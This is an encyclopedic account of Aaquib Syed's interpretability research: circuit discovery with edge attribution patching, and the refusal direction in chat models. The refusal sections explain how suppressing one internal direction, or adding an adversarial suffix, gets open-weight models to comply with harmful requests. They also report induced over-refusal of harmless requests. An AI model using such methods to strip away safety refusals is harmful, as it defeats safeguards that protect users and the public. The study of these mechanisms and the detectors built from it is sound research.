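# Aaquib Syed: career and research in mechanistic interpretability and robustness

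## Education, the MATS program and published work

Aaquib Syed is a machine learning researcher who has published from the University of Maryland, College Park. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior, and on using that knowledge to change trained models.

Most readers know Syed from one of three papers. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced a fast way to find a circuit, the small set of parts inside a language model that carries out a particular task. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), on which Syed was third of seven authors, showed that one direction in a chat model's internal numbers controls whether it refuses a request. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024)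 tried to make models forget facts more thoroughly by changing only the layers that look those facts up. Each paper turns an idea about a model's internals into a procedure that anyone with access to the model's weights can run, which is probably part of why people read them.

### What happens inside a transformer

All of this work concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. From then on it keeps a running vector at every token position. Researchers call this the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own result to it, in two steps:

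x → x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x → x + MLP(x)

The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. A head moves information between positions. For example, in "Tiger Woods plays the sport of", a head at the last word can fetch information that earlier layers added at the name. An MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. Roughly, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

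The entries of the matrices are the model's weights, which stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they include the residual stream.

Training sets a network's weights. A forward pass runs an input through the network, and a loss function L measures how far the output is from the desired one. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight w. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its gradient, w → w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size, and repeats this over many examples. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a model that has already had its main training, usually with far less data. The backward pass also computes gradients for the activations, and Syed's circuit paper depends on these.

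### "Prune and Tune"

Syed's earliest paper is about model compression and has little to do with interpretability. He wrote it with Phillip Guo, who also coauthored the later unlearning work. The paper was selected for a talk at the Tiny Papers day of ICLR 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences.

Its subject was pruning, which aims to reduce the memory and compute a large model needs by setting a share of its weights to zero. That share is called the model's sparsity. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, zeroes the weights that are smallest in absolute value. This takes little compute but is crude, because a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies a large activation. At high sparsity, the damage is usually so severe that the model needs retraining, which takes a lot of compute for a model with billions of weights.

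SparseGPT, a method that Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh published in 2023, avoids the retraining by pruning one weight matrix at a time. For a matrix W and the activations X that enter it on some sample text, SparseGPT computes a new matrix W′ that has the required number of zeros and keeps ‖WX − W′X‖², the change in the matrix's output, small. It adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. The pruning paper *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) explains that this is practical because repairing a single matrix in isolation is a convex quadratic problem with an exact solution, and it takes far less memory than retraining the whole model. SparseGPT can prune a model with 175 billion weights in a few hours on one GPU.

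SparseGPT repairs each matrix separately, so small errors can add up by the time they reach the output. In *Prune and Tune*, Syed and Guo fine-tuned the model for very few training steps during pruning, and found that the resulting models significantly outperformed magnitude-pruned ones at high sparsity. They describe their method as an improvement on SparseGPT, but their abstract compares it with magnitude pruning, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the tuning and how much from SparseGPT.

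The problem they took up persists. Much pruning research has focused on choosing which weights to cut, on the premise that retraining is infeasible. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* returns to adapting the model after the cut. In *Sparsity-Aware Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) still describe the lack of a suitable fine-tuning method as a significant limit on heavily pruned models. Their example is LoRA, the most popular parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, which trains a pair of small matrices and then adds their product to the weights. The product has few zeros, so adding it makes most of the pruned weights nonzero again.

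Sources differ on the author list and year of "Prune and Tune". *PAT* (2024), another pruning paper, cites it with a third author, Sundarapandiyan, who does not appear on the conference's page. Syed's GitHub profile lists the paper under ICLR 2024, but the conference site and the citation in *PAT* both give 2023, so the profile is almost certainly wrong.

### The ARENA hackathon and the circuit paper

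Syed's first interpretability paper came out later in 2023 and gives his university address, which is the earliest dated evidence that he was at Maryland. Syed and his colleagues say it began as a prototype from a hackathon at ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on AI safety. Rusheb Shah and Lucy Farnik also worked on the prototype. The paper's acknowledgments thank Callum McDougall for organizing the course and introducing Syed and his colleagues to interpretability.

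The hackathon team wanted to speed up ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an existing tool that finds circuits in a model by testing the connections between its components one after another. According to the project's description file, *arena hackathon attribution patching*, ACDC needs multiple forward passes for each connection, which takes too much computation for models the size of GPT2-XL or larger. GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and has about 1.5 billion weights, so this limit ruled out nearly every model that people were using. The team planned to use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many connections at once.

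Syed and colleagues described what each of them contributed. Syed and Can Rager, an independent researcher, proposed combining ACDC with attribution patching and built the first prototypes. Arthur Conmy advised them to score the connections between components rather than the components themselves. Syed then got the first results in which this approach beat ACDC, and all three worked on the experiments, figures and code.

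Conmy had been the lead author of ACDC, so he was coauthoring a claim that a method needing less compute outperforms his own. He was independent at the time. By October 2024 he was a research engineer at Google DeepMind, according to *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), written for a course session that taught the two papers together. Conmy's only documented role in Syed's career is as coauthor and adviser on this one paper. There is no evidence that he mentored Syed at MATS, although Syed's mentor there also works at Google DeepMind.

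Syed and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ATTRIB, a workshop on attributing model behavior, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The GitHub profile again gives a date one year late, "NeurIPS 2024". The profile may have the year of a different workshop, BlackboxNLP at the EMNLP conference in 2024, under which Atkinson and Prakash list the paper.

### MATS

MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety. Syed took part in the winter of 2023–24. The evidence is a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, April 27, 2024), which previewed the refusal paper. According to the post, the work was part of Neel Nanda's stream of that cohort, with Wes Gurnee as co-supervisor.

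A stream is a group of fellows who work under one or a few mentors on the kind of problem those mentors care about. According to MATS, applicants submit a general application and then, depending on the streams they choose, may face interviews, coding assessments, work tests or requests for writing samples. Those who get in do full-time research for 10 to 12 weeks. They choose a direction with their mentor and gain independence as the program goes on. Afterwards, they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

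Syed's cohort had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, 16 of them new to the job. It was the first in which MATS employed research managers, who checked in with each fellow every week and wrote reports for the mentors. For winter 2027, MATS advertises a stipend of $19,200, another $24,000 for computing, and free housing, though Syed's terms may have been different. In the refusal paper's acknowledgments, Arditi and colleagues name the charity AI Safety Support as the funder of the MATS work.

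According to the same acknowledgments, Nanda mentored both Syed and Andy Arditi. MATS's page for the paper by Arditi and colleagues also lists the two as the only MATS fellows among the paper's seven authors. Arditi was a joint first author.

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and, according to MATS's page *Neel Nanda*, has about 50 former MATS scholars. He and Syed had been in touch before the program, since the circuit paper thanks Nanda for a helpful discussion. Syed's winter in the stream came shortly before mid-2024, when Nanda became more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability and began moving toward whatever helps with a concrete safety problem. MATS now says that work in his stream may involve studying a model's internals in depth or simply reading its written reasoning carefully.

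Guo and colleagues say they also completed part of their unlearning project during MATS, but not which of the five authors were fellows at the time. Guo and Syed, both at Maryland, contributed equally and flipped a coin to decide whose name would come first. The other authors were Abhay Sheshadri of Georgia Tech, Aidan Ewart of the University of Bristol and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite of Google DeepMind. An early version by Guo, Syed and colleagues, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), appeared at a workshop at the ICML conference. The longer paper followed in October 2024 and appeared in the main ICML proceedings in July 2025.

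Guo was himself a MATS fellow. MATS lists him and Ewart among the fellows behind a paper on latent adversarial training, a method that attacks a model's activations during training to make the model more robust. Syed did not coauthor that paper, though three of his coauthors on other work, Guo, Ewart and Sheshadri, did.

### Stated interests, views on AI risk and present role

On his GitHub profile, as of November 2025, Syed wrote that he likes solving problems in "AI/ML and finance". He gave his main interest as scalable methods to "attribute and edit behaviors and knowledge" in large language models, which fits the circuit and unlearning papers. He also listed competitive programming, low-level languages, and building infrastructure and strategies for trading in financial markets. He displays an algorithmic trading platform written in Java alongside the code for his papers, as well as a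 personal distance monitor from a 2020 project for the Lemelson-MIT InvenTeam program, in which high school teams build inventions.

Syed has made no known public statement of his own on the risks of AI. His account on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, shows only the joint post with Arditi and colleagues. In the introduction to the circuit paper, Syed and his two co-authors write that interpretability at scale could help with the lack of transparency in language models and with "speculative risks about the alignment of machine learning systems". The word "speculative" could be a judgment or just academic caution, and with three authors the sentence may not reflect his view alone. His time in a safety program does not establish his view either, since people join such programs for many reasons.

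No reliable public source gives his present role, his degree subject or a graduation date. The latest dated affiliation is from October 2024, when Guo and colleagues listed him at the University of Maryland and Atkinson and Prakash described him as an undergraduate there. His GitHub profile still gave College Park as his location a year later, but the profile has the wrong year for two papers, so the location may well be out of date too, and it wouldn't establish his current role even if it were correct. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that doesn't establish whether he does, especially since he lists trading among his interests.

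## Finding circuits with edge attribution patching

ACDC tests a model's connections one by one, which takes a lot of computation because even a small model has tens of thousands of them. Syed's circuit paper is mainly about avoiding this computation. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the results of all these tests from two forward passes and one backward pass.

### Circuits and edges

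A popular test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". Researchers use the logit difference to measure how well it does. This is the model's raw score, or logit, for "Mary" as the next token minus its logit for "John".

Only part of the network does this work, and that part is called the circuit. To find it, researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, the attention heads and MLPs. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so each one's input includes the outputs of all the earlier ones, and each of these connections is an edge. GPT-2 small, the model used most in circuit research, has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, 2024). The circuit is the smallest set of components and edges that still does the task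 when researchers replace the activations on all the other edges with activations from a different prompt.

Researchers first worked out the IOI circuit by hand. Some of its heads detect the repeated name, and others, called name movers, directly cause the model to answer "Mary". A complete circuit also includes negative name movers, even though they lower the score of the right answer and the model does better without them.

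### Testing one edge at a time

Activation patching measures how much an edge matters. It needs a second, corrupted prompt that removes the information the task depends on. For IOI, one can change the second "John" to "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as the next word. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but swaps in the corrupted activation at a single edge. If the logit difference drops sharply, that edge was carrying something the model needed. In symbols, with L for the metric and e for the activation on the edge:

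effect of edge = | L(clean prompt, with e set to e_corr) − L(clean prompt) |

ACDC automates the pruning that people used to do by hand. The researcher still chooses the task, the metric and the kind of component to study. ACDC then patches each edge in the graph in turn and deletes it if the metric changes by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit.

Testing each edge takes another forward pass. Because every component connects to all the later ones, doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. Patching every edge of GPT-2 small once would take more than 32,000 passes for a single pair of prompts, and a reliable score has to be averaged over many pairs. Syed and colleagues included plain activation patching in only one of their three comparisons because the other two used GPT-2 small, where it would have required too much computation.

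### The EAP score

EAP replaces the test with an estimate. Treat the metric as a function of the activation on one edge. A first-order Taylor approximation follows the slope at the starting point and ignores any bend in the curve:

L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e is the one at the clean activation. Subtracting L(e_clean) from both sides leaves the estimated effect of the patch, which is the attribution score:

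score = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. EAP averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the clean activation is (1, 2), the corrupted one is (3, 1), and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1). The activation changes by (2, −1), so the score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Suppose that actually patching the edge changes the metric by only 0.2. The estimate is too high because the metric starts out rising at the rate the gradient gives, then flattens before the activation reaches its corrupted value.

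Edge attribution patching scores every edge using three passes through the model. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives all the clean activations, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the corrupted ones, and a backward pass gives the gradients. A component's input is the sum of the outputs arriving along its edges, so a small change to any one of those outputs has the same effect as making that change to the input. All the edges into a component therefore share one gradient. The score for an edge from component u to component v is the change in u's output between the two prompts, dotted with the gradient at v's input. Each pass takes more compute in a bigger model, but the number of passes stays the same.

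Neel Nanda described attribution patching in a 2023 post, and Hanna and colleagues also credit him with EAP. Syed and colleagues say their argument for needing only one backward pass is essentially his. They started from Syed and Rager's idea of combining attribution patching with ACDC, and added a procedure for finding circuits that scores every edge and applies a cutoff. They also made the first comparison with ACDC.

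EAP doesn't work with KL divergence, the metric Conmy and his coauthors had recommended for ACDC. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the normal ones, and it suits any task because it doesn't require naming a right and a wrong answer. But EAP takes its gradient before anything has been patched, when the two sets of probabilities are identical and the divergence is zero. Since KL divergence can't go below zero, this is its minimum, where the gradient is also zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific metrics, such as the logit difference.

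### Tests against circuits found by hand

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks for which other researchers had already published circuits: IOI, docstring and greater-than. In the docstring task, a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small should complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

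They treated the published circuits as correct and varied how many edges each method kept. For each number of edges, they compared the share of the circuit's edges that the method recovered with the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. EAP had the highest average AUC over the three tasks and the highest AUC on two of them, while ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third.

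Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all previous methods, but their experiments don't fully support this. They compared EAP with ACDC and relied on the earlier ACDC paper for the claim that ACDC beats older methods. In their notes on that paper, however, Atkinson and Prakash give ACDC an AUC of 0.596 across all its tasks, against 0.692 for subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. Subnetwork probing also seemed to find circuits in networks with scrambled weights, which shouldn't have been able to do the task. The safer conclusion is that EAP was at least competitive with ACDC on three tasks and used a tiny fraction of the computation.

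EAP's scores were less accurate than this result might suggest. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects measured by real patching and found an R² of 0.27, so the scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as EAP overestimating effects by about a factor of two. Some of the worst errors came from edges that start at the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. When the team moved these activations gradually from clean to corrupted, the metric flattened out along the way, as in the invented example. They suspect that a blend of two tokens' embeddings is unlike any input the model normally receives.

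EAP can rank edges well even when it estimates the sizes of their effects poorly. If it exactly doubled every effect, the order of the edges wouldn't change. Uneven errors can change the order, but they only matter if they move an edge across the cutoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three edges have true effects of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, and EAP scores them 1.1, 1.6 and 0.03. The sizes are wrong and the top two have swapped places, but keeping the two highest-scoring edges still selects the right two. The IOI scores were fairly cleanly separated, with only six edges outside the published circuit scoring above 0.25 or below −0.25.

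These errors also mean that ACDC is still useful. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the docstring task, then ran ACDC on the remaining edges, and the combination recovered the circuit better than EAP alone. They plot the gain but don't state its size. They recommend this order for future work, which makes sense because EAP removes most of the graph with little compute, so ACDC only has to test the edges still in doubt. However, ACDC only removes edges, so it can't restore one that EAP wrongly dropped.

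None of this really explains how an approximation could beat the method it approximates, a result the team call surprising. Part of the explanation may be that they judged the methods against circuits found by hand. Syed and colleagues concede that these circuits are imperfect, so a method that disagrees with one may be right. They also point out that this test is impossible for tasks nobody has worked out yet, where an automatic method would be most useful.

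### EAP-IG and faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues avoided the need for a published circuit by testing faithfulness. They corrupted every edge outside a circuit and checked how much of the model's performance survived:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the metric with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's result on clean prompts and b′ is its result on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

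By this standard, EAP sometimes did badly. In the subject–verb agreement task, GPT-2 small should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". EAP's circuits for this task failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential. So a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still not work.

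Their remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the clean and corrupted inputs in steps, computes the gradient at each step and uses the average in the EAP formula instead of a single gradient. In the invented example, if the gradient averaged (0.12, 0.04) over the steps, the score would be 2 × 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.2, which matches the true effect. Five steps were enough in practice, so the method still takes little compute. KL divergence also works again, because its gradient is no longer zero once the input has moved away from the clean prompt.

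EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks the team tried, though on IOI both methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact patching soon passed 0.8. Oddly, EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects. Its ranking agreed with exact patching less well than EAP's did over all the edges, but better over roughly the top 50. This supports the argument about ranking, since most edges hardly matter and mistakes near the top do the most damage.

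### The MIB benchmark

Since 2025 researchers have had a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on four models of up to 8 billion weights. One of its two measures takes circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and adds up how far their faithfulness is from 1. Zero is best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give these scores for IOI:

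| Model | Random circuit | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Plain EAP holds up better here than in the earlier faithfulness tests. It even beats EAP-IG on the harder set of science questions with Llama-3.1, scoring 0.18 to EAP-IG's 0.22, where lower is better. It does worse on MIB's other measure, which gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task more strongly. On IOI with Qwen-2.5, for example, EAP scores 0.26 and EAP-IG scores 1.63.

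The 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe drew eight new methods from three teams, and several of the methods built on EAP. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which edges to cut. Another recomputed EAP-IG scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Both teams matched or beat the strongest baselines on most of the tests they entered.

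Researchers were still using MIB in October 2026, when *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested a newer method on twelve of the benchmark's model-task combinations. EAP and EAP-IG also remain baselines for newer methods, including the one Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Patching*. Their method needs only paraphrases of a prompt and no corrupted version, and they report results comparable to or better than those of the EAP family.

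### How much circuits change

The main criticism of EAP and its descendants today is that they don't always find the same circuit twice. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first used exact patching on GPT-2 small and found that even an edge's true effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. EAP's scores varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. They then resampled the data many times and extracted a new circuit each time with EAP-IG. Two such circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

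The circuit also depends on the method's settings. On the greater-than task with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and what it substitutes for the clean activations produced a circuit with almost no overlap (0.086) with the typical one. Méloux and colleagues count all edges equally, so the overlap could be low even if the most important edges stay the same. In contrast to their basic finding, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of research, classes EAP and EAP-IG among its stable algorithms and reports that the circuits they find change little when the data changes.

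Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the variation to the models themselves. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. If that is typical, averaging over many templates mixes several circuits, and there may be no single circuit for the task. Méloux and colleagues found a milder effect, with an average overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues' modified version of EAP-IG can reduce the variation caused by resampling. It weights each step between the clean and corrupted inputs by how far the activation moves, rather than equally, and its circuits were at least as consistent as EAP-IG's.

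A circuit that recurs across prompts may still not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of whole heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components in a single prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's prompts. But knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks also overlapped more (0.56) than the circuits that EAP-IG and a rival method, relevance patching, found for the same task (0.23). I think this is a serious problem for anyone who reads a list of components as an explanation of one behavior.

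However, circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying only how common the words in the prompt were. The circuits looked different, but edges found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They attribute the differences to redundant routes in the models, with small differences in the data determining which route the pruning keeps. This matters less for understanding what a model computes than for changing the model, which requires choosing particular components. In *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which is otherwise critical of such targeting, EAP markedly outperformed ACDC and another pruning method at picking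 which components to fine-tune.

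## The refusal direction in chat models

Arditi and colleagues began the work for the refusal paper by using activation patching and attribution patching to look for the circuit that makes a chat model decline a harmful request. They found a rough outline of the circuit but learned little from it. They then studied what its components write into the residual stream.

### Concepts as directions

An activation corresponds to a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. Each activation in the residual stream has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model and 5,120 in the 14-billion-weight version. A direction is an arrow in this space. A model represents a concept as a direction if its activations lie further along the arrow when the concept is more strongly present, whatever else they contain. The arrow usually runs at an angle to all the axes, so no single number represents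 the concept.

The difference in means is a simple way to find such an arrow. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations near the end of each prompt, just before the reply begins, and averaged each set:

direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the difference would be (2, 0), which points along the first axis. The second number cancels because it is the same in both averages. In a real model, anything that varies equally in both sets, such as request length, should also cancel.

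Shortening the arrow to length 1 gives (1, 0). A new prompt's score is the dot product of this vector with the prompt's activation, so the activation's second coordinate has no effect. A prompt at (2.8, 5) scores 2.8, close to the harmful average of 3, and one at (1.2, 5) scores 1.2, close to the harmless average of 1.

These ideas were not new in 2024. A supervisor of the paper, evidently Neel Nanda, later commented on the preview post by Arditi and colleagues that he had already considered it "standard wisdom" that most concepts are single directions. He added that he often meets people who wrongly think the paper introduced steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior.

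### Correlation, cause and only cause

A direction might merely correlate with refusal, so that activations lie further along it when the model refuses. It might also cause refusal, so that moving the activations along it changes whether the model refuses. Or it might be the only direction that has this effect.

Correlation is easy to find and doesn't prove much, because a direction can track harm very well and still predict refusal poorly. As Arditi and colleagues point out, Andy Zou and coauthors had already found directions in 2023 that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy. The accuracy barely changed when Zou's team added text that stopped the model from refusing.

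In the 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction causes refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they added about as much of it to the activations as harmful requests normally produce, the models refused harmless requests. For example, when asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B answered that providing the list would be "unethical and potentially harmful". The team found this result unsurprising, since Zou and coauthors had raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in a similar way. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, which the team took as a warning that the safety training of open-weight models is brittle.

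Neither test shows that the direction is the only cause. A lamp can be wired so that either of two switches turns it off, or so that either turns it on, so finding one switch that works doesn't rule out another. Arditi and colleagues accurately describe their work as an "existence proof", since they showed that each model has at least one direction with these effects.

Their title is easy to read as a stronger claim, and the preview post did make one. It reported that harmful and harmless prompts separate along a single axis, and called this and a related finding strong evidence that refusal is represented in one dimension. But this evidence is correlational and doesn't rule out other directions that also control refusal.

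### Syed's part and the paper's limits

According to the author contributions, Syed ran early experiments on the paper's central question, whether directions like this one have causal effects. Andy Arditi led the project, and he and Oscar Obeso ran most of the experiments that the paper reports. Arditi and Obeso had also studied refusal together before the MATS project, under Nina Rimsky, a co-author of the paper.

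He also identified the one adversarial input that the paper analyzes, a text suffix that gets a model to comply when added to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why the suffix works, and found that it keeps the direction weak at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its reply. This explanation is plausible, but a single suffix can't show that other attacks work the same way.

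The paper's authors acknowledge other limits. They tested no proprietary models and didn't know whether the finding would hold for later or larger models. They chose the direction heuristically, by computing a difference in means at each layer and testing the candidates, so a better direction may exist. They also didn't know what the direction represents. They called it the refusal direction for convenience, but it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person would recognize. This was hard to settle with their data because the harmful requests and the refused requests were mostly the same.

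### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. The directions they found worked better than the difference in means at making models refuse harmless requests, which confirmed the earlier team's suspicion that its method could be improved.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. The regions they found are cones. A cone starts from a few perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … and contains every mixture of them with weights that are zero or positive:

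r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ ≥ 0

In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions in a cone worked poorly, especially in smaller models. But even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so the refusal direction is not unique.

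These directions could still act through the same mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because later layers can mix what earlier layers keep separate. Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one direction also weakened another that was perpendicular to it. They therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if suppressing either one doesn't change the other's strength at any layer they check. Several directions passed, and their effects added up when the team combined them, which is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are.

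The main weakness is that the team trained all their directions on the same target replies, which they admit may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also generated those replies using the original difference in means, so the search favored directions that reproduced its effects. Such a search can also find directions that a model never normally uses. As a check, the team showed that text alone could weaken one of the independent directions, so ordinary input can at least affect that one.

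### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what the refusal direction represents. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they collected harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless ones that models had refused.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that chat software adds. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then responded wrongly. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse. Arditi and colleagues had taken their direction from around this later position, so "refusal" looks like the right name for it.

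Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position, again as a difference in means. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart by counting refusals. They therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

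A reader of the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it, so the refusal direction may not control refusal if it only produces "No" here. The reply was that the direction is named for its effect, which is to produce words of refusal, and that this may be shallower than a true refusal. The objection also weakens half of the test, because a push toward negative words would produce "No" whether or not the model still treated the request as harmless. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that the harmfulness direction does something different.

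*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a more recent study of refusal across languages in one multilingual model, supports the separation. It reports that the model detects harm in its middle layers and produces refusals in its late ones. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. This would explain how a model can recognize harm equally well in several languages and still refuse less often in some of them.

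Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. This fits the earlier analysis of Syed's suffix. A detector that measures the harmfulness signal can therefore catch prompts that the model fails to refuse. On prompts that use persuasion, their detector for Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text.

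### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, for example because a question lacks necessary details or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used 11 sets of requests that covered such cases, several kinds of harmful request, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. They computed a difference in means for each set in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights.

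They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a balanced test set on which the unmodified models refused half of the prompts that called for refusal and half of the harmless ones. With any direction added, Gemma refused at least 92% of each kind. The style of the replies varied with the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

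Part of this similarity comes from how strongly Joad and colleagues applied the directions, since their effects can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything. They also tried weaker settings and found the same overall trade-off, though some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception, as adding it left Qwen's refusal rates nearly unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

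Overlap between the directions explains some of the rest. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation one unit along the first also moves it half a unit along the second. Joad and colleagues looked for the source of this overlap using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to one style or subject.

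However, different kinds of refusal don't all depend on the same direction. When the team suppressed the safety direction, the models still declined many requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. This is the most direct evidence against reading the 2024 title as a claim about all refusal.

### One direction is enough, but not the only one

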